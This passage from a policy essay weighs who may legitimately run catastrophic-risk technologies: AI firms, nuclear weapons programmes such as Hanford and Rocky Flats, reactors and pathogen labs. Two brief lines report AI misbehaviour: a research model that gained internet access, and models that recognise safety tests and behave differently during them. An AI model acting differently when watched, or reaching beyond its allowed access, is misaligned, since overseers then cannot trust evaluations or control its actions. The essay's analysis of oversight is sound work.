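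After 30 years without an accident, the upper bound on a laboratory's yearly risk of an accident is 3/30, or one in ten (9.5 per cent by the exact equation). A laboratory with that record could therefore still be more likely than not to have an accident in the next decade. Lowering the bound to one in a million per year would take three million years without an accident.

For shorter periods, the exact equation is more accurate than the rule. The Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, and 18 years without a disaster exclude only a yearly risk above about 15 per cent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its four years exclude only a yearly risk above about 53 per cent. Even this is too generous to the AI companies, because the calculation assumes a constant danger, and they keep releasing more capable models.

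These are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the rule of three as pessimistic, and more so when analysts combine several such bounds. We can dismiss the idea that the collider has a 15 per cent chance of destroying the Earth each year because of the evidence from physics, to which the safe years add almost nothing.

A safe record is even weaker evidence when the accident would kill everyone. Imagine a thousand planets that each run a machine with a yearly risk of one in ten. After 30 years, about 42 of them would still have inhabitants, all with perfect safety records. A survivor might argue that her survival is some evidence that the risk is low, because she would probably be dead if it were high, but even if she is right, the record supports only the earlier bound of one in ten. The white dwarfs and neutron stars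 in CERN's argument do not have this problem, because if tiny black holes had destroyed them, people on Earth would still be here to notice.

Small accidents are better evidence. Repeated leaks at a reactor warn of a worse failure, and OpenAI got a similar warning in 2026 when a research model gained access to the internet. But outsiders can learn from these events only if someone records and reports them honestly, which is a matter of procedure. With a collider, no smaller accident would warn that it could destroy the Earth.

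When a disaster could happen only once, the case that an institution serves people well must therefore rest partly on evidence that it follows a good procedure. Outsiders can ask the questions about reviewers that Johnson wants judges to ask, and can find out whether anyone had the power to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane similarly use openness as a proxy for performance that outsiders cannot judge. A good procedure is fallible evidence, since a committee that followed it perfectly could still approve a deadly machine. But most people cannot check the physics, so a good procedure is their best reason to believe the physicists.

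### Do AI's benefits justify its risks?

If AI models helped to cure several cancers, the companies that built them could say they had served the public better than most governments, whether or not anyone had voted for them. Such benefits should count. But benefits arrive steadily, while a catastrophe would arrive once, so an assessment based on results would favour the companies until the disaster, however dangerous their work had been all along.

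Buchanan and Keohane's comparison with feasible alternatives is a more demanding test. The companies would have to do better than a slower programme that delivered the same cures after an independent body had checked the models. They might pass, because people would die waiting for the slower programme, but a list of cures would not be enough to show this.

Producing benefits also does not give anyone the right to decide for other people, just as doubling a neighbour's savings does not excuse taking them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives the example of social media platforms, which made it much easier for people to speak and organize, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what people may post, much as a court would. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify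 how a company uses its power but not its having that power.

Like Weber, Abiri calls power legitimate when people regard it as rightful, but one of his own examples shows that their belief can be poor evidence that it is rightful. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that giving a policy legal form made Chinese respondents see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. A company could likewise win public acceptance with official-looking rules and still have no right to endanger anyone.

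His recommendations are still useful. He recommends that institutions people already recognize as lawmakers adopt the important rules for AI, explain them in familiar forms and give people an impartial way to challenge decisions. He has in mind systems that rank posts or filter job applicants, where a rejected applicant can appeal afterwards. For a catastrophic risk, people would have to be able to challenge the decision before the company trained or released the model.

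The companies' argument from competition is stronger. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution with a serious defect may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to fix the defect. A careful company in a race with careless ones might meet these conditions for a while, but only if it were working to end its own power to decide alone.

### Could a vote authorize a reckless project?

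Suppose a parliament votes, by 60 per cent to 40, to switch on a machine that would make electricity cheaper but has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The decision has excellent input legitimacy, and the procedure may have been flawless.

Scharpf argues that citizens' input alone can justify a decision only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which a hostile or even a selfish majority does not. That is why democracies also have constitutional rights, independent courts and other checks on the majority. Buchanan and Keohane similarly hold that democratic approval does not excuse a government that persecutes a minority, and they count physical security among the least disputed human rights.

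The members of the majority in this example would die too, which shows that they are sincere and are not persecuting anyone. But it does not give them the right to gamble with the lives of children and of the people who voted no.

A parliament still has the right to make some bad bargains. If a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster and modest benefits, reasonable people can disagree about whether to run it, and a vote is a fair way to decide. Somewhere between that chance and one in ten, running it goes from unwise to something no majority has the right to approve. The German Constitutional Court's requirement that current science practically exclude an apocalyptic harm is one place to draw the line.

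The parliament's vote also depends on the risk estimate it is given. If the people who want the machine produced that estimate and nobody else could check it, the parliament may have misunderstood the danger it approved. A say in the decision therefore counts for more than a clean record, but only if the danger is within limits and someone independent has described it honestly.

### Scoring AI governance

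Researchers have begun to apply these three headings to AI. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) uses them to examine the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Anthropic created the protocol and in December 2025 gave it to a foundation whose top tier of members is limited to eight companies. Anyone may contribute, which helps on input, but the cap on top-tier members hurts. The work is public, which helps on throughput, but two people have the final say over the protocol for life, and the community cannot remove them.

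By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's main protocols, fills many of its senior positions through a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors. Contributors can also petition to remove leaders. Even there, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of the draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Bucknall and colleagues do not judge the results of the newer protocol, and they concede that control by a small group might make it more secure. But they cite Schmidt's view that a poor process can undermine the other two kinds of legitimacy.

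In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute rated six arrangements, including the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary safety commitments of frontier AI developers. Rost rated each arrangement "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing" on each of six criteria, which were legitimacy, accountability, the power to correct a system, freedom from domination, decision-making at the right level, and resilience.

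The companies' commitments were rated failing on legitimacy, accountability, freedom from domination and resilience, and strained on the other two criteria. Rost mainly objects that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The Food and Drug Administration, which can recall a product, had no failing ratings and was rated strained only on resilience.

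Rost acknowledges that one person designed the questions and gave all the ratings, and that six cases are too few to show whether the companies did badly because their models are so capable or because their commitments are voluntary. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

Some of the ratings also look too harsh. Rost judges legitimacy by whether an arrangement gives public reasons that people could reasonably accept, but the case for failing the companies begins with their lack of democratic authorization, which is a different matter. Anthropic does publish its reasons at length. Rost also says that the companies don't have to justify their safety decisions to any body, but OpenAI has had to report to two state attorneys general since its restructuring in 2025. These objections might raise a rating or two from "failing" to "strained", but the commitments would still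 be inadequate because outsiders have little power to refuse a release.

Rost also identifies a problem with relying on good procedure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but tests of an AI model can only show that it has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. Models can also recognize safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and behave differently during them. An honest, independent and well-funded reviewer might therefore find nothing wrong with a dangerous model. A sound procedure for AI would have to let the reviewer stop a release solely because the evidence is insufficient.

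## What happened when states ran dangerous programmes in secret?

Voters cannot check a danger that their government hides from them. During the Second World War and the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments ran state-funded weapons programmes on the orders of senior officials, and hid the risks from hundreds of thousands of people who lived nearby. These programmes are the strongest evidence against trusting an institution just because it is public.

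### The Trinity test

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether such a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, did the calculations and soon concluded that this could not happen.

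Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test. Fusion could spread through the air only if the burning region produced energy faster than it lost it, so they compared the energy from fusing nitrogen with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. When unsure of a number, they chose one that made the danger look worse. The losses still always exceeded the gains, though the ratio fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the inside of the bomb. Even a perfectly efficient bomb would have needed to consume more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Trinity bomb consumed about one kilogram.

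Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people then alive, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later denied that the test had been a gamble, because the calculations showed that igniting the atmosphere was impossible rather than unlikely.

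If Bethe was right, and the 1946 report supports him, Trinity carried no real risk of ending the world. The scientists deserve credit for asking whether it did, but nobody outside the project could check their answer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave the final go-ahead that morning. President Truman had known about the bomb since April and wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. Most members of Congress had voted money for the project without knowing what it was. The physicist Robert Serber recalled that the ignition question reached Washington in a document, where officials kept rediscovering it, but there is no good evidence that anyone raised it with Truman. Germany had surrendered in May, so Compton's comparison with Nazi rule no longer applied.

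Johnson points out that the question was still secret in June 1946, when Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, so legislators could not have considered it.

Fallout was a more ordinary but real danger. The army did not evacuate the families living downwind of the Trinity test, and it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Towers in later tests kept the fireball off the ground, which reduces fallout, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, finds no evidence that anyone considered this for Trinity.

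### Hanford and the Green Run

The plutonium for Trinity came from Hanford, a site on the Columbia River in Washington State that Groves chose partly because few people lived there. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and radioactive iodine-131 escaped through the chimneys. Hanford's scientists did not yet know in the 1940s that cows that ate contaminated grass passed the iodine into their milk. The iodine collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk, especially children.

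The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate secret radiation research, found that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 20 curies.

The managers knew early on that radioactive iodine was a problem. When the contractor, Du Pont, proposed a practice evacuation of the workers' camp, Groves refused because it would destroy the project's security. In 1946, a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, toured nearby farms as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture. He and two security agents told farmers that they were testing a device that measured the health and vigour of animals, but it was measuring radioactive iodine in the animals' thyroids.

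In 1947, a safety panel told the new Atomic Energy Commission that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949, Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak by letting fuel cool for longer and cleaning the exhaust gas.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. On the night of 2 December, in an experiment called the Green Run, Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and left the gas-cleaning equipment off. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, puts the recorded release at about 7,800 curies of iodine-131, roughly twice the forecast. A later recalculation raised the estimate to 11,000 curies. The weather was worse than planned,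 and the plume hung over the area for days. Iodine in some animals' thyroids reached 80 times Hanford's limit.

It is still unclear who authorized the release in that weather. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's health division, told ACHRE that he made the decision himself and recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Another official told GAO that the Atomic Energy Commission had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had overruled it. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel negligible but reported that his health staff would resist a repeat. The benefit is also uncertain. ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work.

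The public learned of the Green Run only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released historical documents that citizens' groups had asked for. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, the department released most of the report on the experiment in 1989 after a Freedom of Information Act request. The Air Force kept some passages secret. GAO's staff read them and found no sign that the Green Run had tested radiation on people, which some neighbours had feared. They also documented 12 other planned releases at three other sites between 1948 and 1952.

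The evidence that officials deceived Hanford's neighbours is stronger than the evidence that the iodine made them ill. ACHRE judged the health effects of the Green Run to be quite limited, and the release was about 1 per cent as large as those of the peak years. A federally funded study of 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as young children found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. But the planners of the Green Run did not know the main way the iodine would reach people, so they could not have known that the harm would be small.

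### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium triggers for American nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned the plant, but Dow Chemical and then Rockwell International ran it. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* explains that the contracts covered the companies' costs and added a profit based on subjective performance ratings. The companies bore little of the financial risk.

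In 1957, a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves, and contaminated the building. Smoke from the fire probably carried plutonium towards Denver. Two years later, staff discovered drums of radioactive waste leaking onto an open field. In May 1969, another glovebox fire spread through a building that held more than three tonnes of plutonium. It was the most expensive industrial accident in the United States until then. Firefighters saved the roof, and a general told Congress the following year that the fire had come close to contaminating hundreds of square miles.

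Scientists outside the government then tested the soil. *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats*, a history by the campaign group Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, credits Edward Martell and Stuart Poet with finding plutonium beyond the fence and telling the public. In 1970, after the wind had spread contaminated soil across the Denver area, officials admitted that the drums had been leaking.

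The plant operated for another 19 years, despite protests that drew more than 10,000 people. On 6 June 1989, about 80 FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents arrived with a search warrant. They had gained entry on the pretext of discussing an eco-terrorism threat, according to NTI's *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility*, which calls this the only time one American government agency has raided another. The plant never made triggers again. Investigators later reported that more than 60 pounds of plutonium, enough for several bombs, had collected in the ventilation ducts.

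Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Under the plea bargain, no individual faced charges, although members of the grand jury had wanted to indict several people. About 15,000 landowners near the Rocky Flats plant spent 26 years suing Dow and Rockwell before a $375 million settlement (Courthouse News, *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*). Taxpayers paid for it because the government had promised to cover such claims against the two companies.

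### Experiments on patients, prisoners and children

The advisory committee mainly studied research in which doctors deliberately exposed people to radiation. It counted nearly 4,000 experiments that the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that probably did no harm.

Some experiments were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, in order to set safety limits for the programme's workers. They mostly chose patients whom they expected to die soon, but several lived for many years. The committee found evidence that at most one of the 18 had agreed to the injection. At a state school in Massachusetts, researchers fed boys breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers and told their parents only about a special diet. As late as the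 1960s and early 1970s, researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington.

In April 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to keep secret any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Later that year, the commission's general manager set conditions for such experiments in a letter that contains one of the first known uses of the phrase "informed consent". The committee found little sign that these conditions reached the doctors.

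The plutonium patients remained anonymous until 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of them in The Albuquerque Tribune. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then opened the department's records. Clinton apologized in October 1995, and a year later the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

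### Mayak and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union treated the people living near its plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, far worse. From 1949 until the mid-1950s, the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers used for drinking and for watering their cattle. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away from the river, mostly without telling them why.

On 29 September 1957, the cooling system of a waste tank at Mayak failed, and the waste dried out, overheated and exploded. About 20 million curies of radioactive material escaped. Most of it fell close to the tank, but roughly a tenth drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived. Officials moved about 1,000 people from the nearest villages within days and about 10,000 over the next two years. The accident takes its name from Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city that served the plant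 did not appear on maps.

The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Files the CIA released the following year showed that it had known of an accident for well over a decade. Critics suspected that the agency had stayed silent to protect the reputation of the American nuclear industry. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989.

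In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting a breach of international law. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB seized hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples.

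Some well-informed outsiders, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson was then able to lead a team to the city. The team found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which ruled out meat as the source.

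The American cases are more damaging than the Soviet ones to the argument for democratic authority, because elected presidents and Congresses created and funded the American programmes. The Soviet government had no mandate from voters, so its conduct need not trouble a defender of that argument.

### Which failures came from being public?

All these programmes were secret, and their public status made the secrecy worse. A company can hide documents and make its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but it cannot make disclosure a crime against the state. Officials used this power to avoid embarrassment as well as to stop spies. When Parker warned in 1954 that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing, he and others worried about public relations as well as revealing how much plutonium Hanford made. Hanford gave the public no figures or warning about contaminated fish until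 many years later.

Pressure to produce explains many of the releases themselves. Hanford let iodine escape in the rush to build a bomb, and Mayak dumped waste in the river because its builders were racing to catch up with the United States. A company hurrying to launch a product might take similar risks.

The Atomic Energy Commission also judged its own safety, under the arrangement Congress made in 1946. Self-regulation sometimes worked, as when the commission dramatically cut Hanford's iodine emissions while the public knew nothing about them. But outsiders may check for hazards that the operator does not. In 1973, Colorado's health department, not the plant, discovered that radioactive tritium from Rocky Flats had reached a nearby town's water supply.

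The government's legal immunity meant that neighbours could rarely sue it. They sued its contractors instead, but the government had promised to pay the contractors' bills, which further weakened the threat of lawsuits. The Department of Energy also maintained that the law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court ruled against it in 1984.

By 1970, people in Denver knew about the fires at the Rocky Flats plant and the plutonium in the soil, yet the plant kept running until investigators arrived with the power to search it. Publicity gave people a reason to object, but they also needed an authority that could enter the plant and prosecute.

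### What Congress and the courts repaired

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that reviews safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. It can inspect the sites and send recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must answer publicly. The secretary may reject a recommendation after giving reasons, and the board cannot fine anyone or close a building, so the Department of Energy still decides what to do about the dangers the board identifies.

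In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past hazardous-waste violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress waived it later that year in the Federal Facility Compliance Act, so states can now fine federal plants under hazardous-waste law. The Act does not cover purely radioactive material, which the department still regulates largely by itself.

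At Hanford, thousands of people sued the former contractors from 1990 onwards. The companies argued that they had only followed government orders, but the courts rejected this defence. In the first trial, in 2005, two of the six plaintiffs won a total of about $545,000. The remaining cases were not settled until 2015, after many plaintiffs had died. The government again paid the companies' legal bills.

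In 1990, Congress set up a scheme to compensate people outside the courts, mainly uranium workers and people downwind of nuclear tests. The scheme did not include New Mexico families who had lived downwind of Trinity. A law of July 2025 added them, along with people who had lived near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that awards to newly eligible people had passed $1 billion. By then, the department had received more than 67,000 claims under the new law and approved more than 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026).

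Most downwind claimants now receive $100,000, twice the previous amount, and do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. But they must apply by the end of 2027, 82 years after the Trinity test. People who lived downwind of Hanford still do not qualify, although a separate programme compensates its former workers.

The contaminated land will take much longer to clean up. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's future clean-up costs at $538.6 billion as of 30 September 2025, or about $4,000 per American household. This excludes sites that nobody yet has a workable method for cleaning up. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the work could continue until 2122.

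Hanford accounts for most of the uncertainty in the cleanup estimates. In 2016, the department estimated that finishing the site would cost $107 billion, and in 2019 it raised this to between $323 billion and $677 billion. Its April 2025 estimate was between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, Exchange Monitor reported. That year, the department's auditors would not vouch for its figures for Hanford and three other sites. These sums are a poor measure of the harm to people, because they also depend on how thoroughly the government chooses to clean. GAO estimates that the department could save up to $210 billion by setting more of Hanford's less radioactive waste in grout, a kind of cement, instead of glass.

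Washington State can enforce clean-up deadlines at Hanford under a 1989 agreement with the federal government. State officials told Tri-Cities Business News (2026) that meeting the deadlines would take $6.76 billion in 2027. The federal office in charge had about $8.5 billion for all its sites in 2025. The state can take the Department of Energy to court, but Congress decides how much money the clean-up gets.

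### Was war a special case?

Defenders of public authority can argue that these governments faced enemies who might have destroyed them, and that a peacetime laboratory has no such excuse for secrecy. This is partly true. The United States could not have announced the purpose of the Manhattan Project in 1944, and ACHRE accepted that national security can sometimes justify secret releases of radiation.

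But ACHRE distinguished between hiding how a weapon works, hiding why the government is doing something dangerous, and hiding the danger itself. The government often warned people about later bomb tests while keeping the bomb's design secret. It could also have warned Hanford's neighbours about the iodine in the late 1940s without publishing its plutonium output, though the Defense Department feared that even a general description of Hanford's pollution controls would help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The military case for secrecy is weakest for the plutonium patients, since telling them what was in the syringe would have done the country very little harm.

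Governments also tend to keep using the wartime excuse after the war ends, because they can find reasons to prolong the emergency when they regard a technology as vital to their rivalry with another power. The Green Run took place in peacetime, two years after the commission's own panel had said that wartime risks were no longer acceptable, and the drums at Rocky Flats were still leaking in the 1960s.

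Public status also explains much of how the truth came out. Citizens used the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to federal agencies. Congress had its own auditors, and a president could appoint a committee and open the files. Companies have no comparable duty to open their records, though lawsuits have forced tobacco and asbestos firms to hand over theirs.

A state can also pay clean-up bills that a company could not. The federal government can spread its bill over a century, while a company can pay only until its assets run out. But most of the people who pay did not make the decisions, and the prospect of later generations paying did not make officials careful in 1949.

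These remedies also came very late. Hanford's neighbours did not learn about the Green Run for 37 years, and compensation for New Mexico took more than twice as long. Such delays are unjust to farmers with thyroid disease, but some of them are at least alive to receive an apology. No remedy could have followed if the test had ignited the atmosphere, the possibility Teller had raised. In July 1945, nobody outside the project could both see the calculation of that risk and forbid the test.

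## Are public operators safer than private ones?

The weapons plants, including Hanford, had no private counterparts, so their record cannot show whether private owners would have been more careful. A fair comparison needs public and private operators that do the same work under the same rules, as many American power plants, hospitals and water utilities do.

### When one government polices another

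*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares how well public and private operators obeyed two federal environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, it uses records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned about one in nine of the plants and nearly one in five of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it uses records from 2010 to 2013 on all 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned almost nine-tenths of those.

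A raw comparison could mislead, since a public hospital may serve a poorer area than a private one. Konisky and Teodoro therefore used regression to estimate the effect of public ownership while controlling for each facility's size and previous violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to be breaking the clean air rules, and about 20 per cent more likely to be high-priority violators, meaning that their breaches were serious and often persistent. Public water utilities committed 14 per cent more health violations, such as letting a contaminant exceed its limit, and 29 per cent more monitoring violations, such as taking too few samples. Only about 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals were breaking the clean air rules, so the 9 per cent difference amounts to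 roughly one extra violator in every hundred public facilities.

The gap in monitoring is the most worrying one for dangerous technology. A utility may exceed a health limit because its river is dirty, but it usually skips a test because of bad management, and an operator that does not test cannot know what it is releasing.

Regulators were also about 20 per cent less likely to fine public plants and hospitals that broke the clean air rules than private ones. Differences in other penalties also favoured public operators, but they were small enough to be due to chance.

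Konisky and Teodoro explain both results by arguing that public operators find compliance harder and penalties less threatening. A company can usually recover the price of a new filter from its customers, while the manager of a city-owned plant has to persuade politicians to fund one. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the residents whom the regulator is trying to protect, and a regulator can revoke a company's licence but cannot realistically shut down the Navy. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, Congress granted it an exemption.

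When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean air analysis to all types of facility, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of the facilities, since a city incinerator and an aluminium smelter have little in common. An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, had concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its figures show several differences between public and private systems and broadly agree with their own. Public operators may also get the hardest jobs, because they often have to serve customers no company wants. The study is therefore good evidence that public ownership does not make an operator more law-abiding, but weaker evidence that it makes an operator less so.

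### Half of America's reactors change hands

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The new owners had to sell at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would spend less on safety.

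In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this fear by comparing the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if incidents fell from five a year to three at the sold reactors and from five to four at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be one fewer incident a year. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed safety equally at all reactors, such as a new federal rule.

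Hausman looked at unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because such incidents are rare. The sold reactors also produced about 10 per cent more electricity, which might have led to more incidents.

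In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because shutdowns cost them more. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each idle day costs its owner $720,000. A utility whose prices were set to cover its costs lost less from a shutdown, so it had less reason to improve maintenance.

Lei and Tsai (2019, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*) reanalysed the unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors of method and data. The improvement became much smaller, and it was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019, *Comment*) replied to the issues they raised. An improvement that depends on two years is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. There is also no sign that the sales made reactors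 more dangerous, as was originally feared, though with so few incidents a small deterioration could have gone unnoticed.

### The sellers were already private

Hausman's study is not mainly a comparison of public and private ownership, because the reactors mostly passed from one private owner to another. The main change was in how the owner made money. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), which confirms the rise in output, describes the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities.

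In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) separately recorded whether the owners of reactors in 38 countries were mainly public or private, whether they also ran the power grid, and whether they sold electricity in a competitive market. The combination can vary even within one company. Électricité de France, which the French state controls, sold power competitively in Britain while charging French households regulated prices. Benson found that market reforms were associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but with modest gains or none elsewhere.

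Benson also cites research on Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Breakdowns that forced a plant to stop then fell by 25 per cent. A public operator can evidently improve a good deal without being privatised if someone holds it accountable for its results.

Reliability is only a rough guide to safety. A reactor may run with few interruptions because it is well maintained, or because its manager keeps it running after a doubtful warning to avoid losing a day's income. The profit motive can also discourage spending on safety equipment. Another study that Benson cites found that coal plants became less likely to install expensive pollution controls after utilities sold them. This may not mean they polluted more, because price regulation had rewarded utilities for buying expensive equipment, and private plants in competitive markets cut their emissions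 more than private plants in regulated markets.

Scrutiny by outsiders may matter more than either ownership or markets. Benson's *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety incidents. Reviews also tended to take longer where state governments were more involved. The reviewers may have caught faults that would have caused trouble later. The correlation held after Benson controlled for many of the obvious differences between reactors, but other differences might still explain it.

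### Pathogen laboratories and the source of their money

Even these imperfect comparisons are impossible for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, because public and private ones do not have to report the same things. The best-known American lapses happened in government laboratories. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because one of its laboratories had passed on samples that it wrongly believed were dead. In July, a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a government storage room near Washington. That month, the CDC also disclosed that it had sent another federal laboratory a flu sample contaminated with the far more dangerous H5N1 bird flu virus. Nobody fell ill in any of these incidents.

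These lapses show that a public health mission and expert staff do not prevent carelessness, but they do not show that private laboratories are more careful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, sets the main American safety rules for genetic engineering experiments as a condition of its funding (NIH 2026). Institutions that receive its money must have a biosafety committee and report significant accidents, and the public can obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The rules do not bind companies that take no NIH money, although some follow them voluntarily. Published accidents would therefore be more common at publicly funded laboratories even if private ones were equally careless.

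Private laboratories have some legal duties. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates everyone who holds any of the most dangerous known pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work. The CDC runs the programme jointly with the Department of Agriculture, so one part of the agency responsible for the anthrax lapse enforces the rules on everyone else. But the programme works mainly from a list, which may not include a virus that somebody has recently made more dangerous.

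Gain-of-function research alters germs so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species, usually to predict how a virus might evolve or to design vaccines. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for such work where it might be dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect the next day. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. It also required a strategy within 180 days for research without federal funding (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025).

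The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms, which are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. A new review body must examine proposals for research close to what the policy bans and publish its recommendations every year. Its members must not have conflicts of interest, but the agencies that fund the research set up the body and make the final decision on each proposal. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

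The policy covers some privately funded research. A university with federal grants must tell the government every year about any potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that other funders support. But the government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so might affect their eligibility for grants later. That warning gives a company that never intends to apply no reason to comply. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organizations would need further legislation, and a working group will explore the options for private work. The deadline for the strategy on non-federal research had passed eight months earlier.

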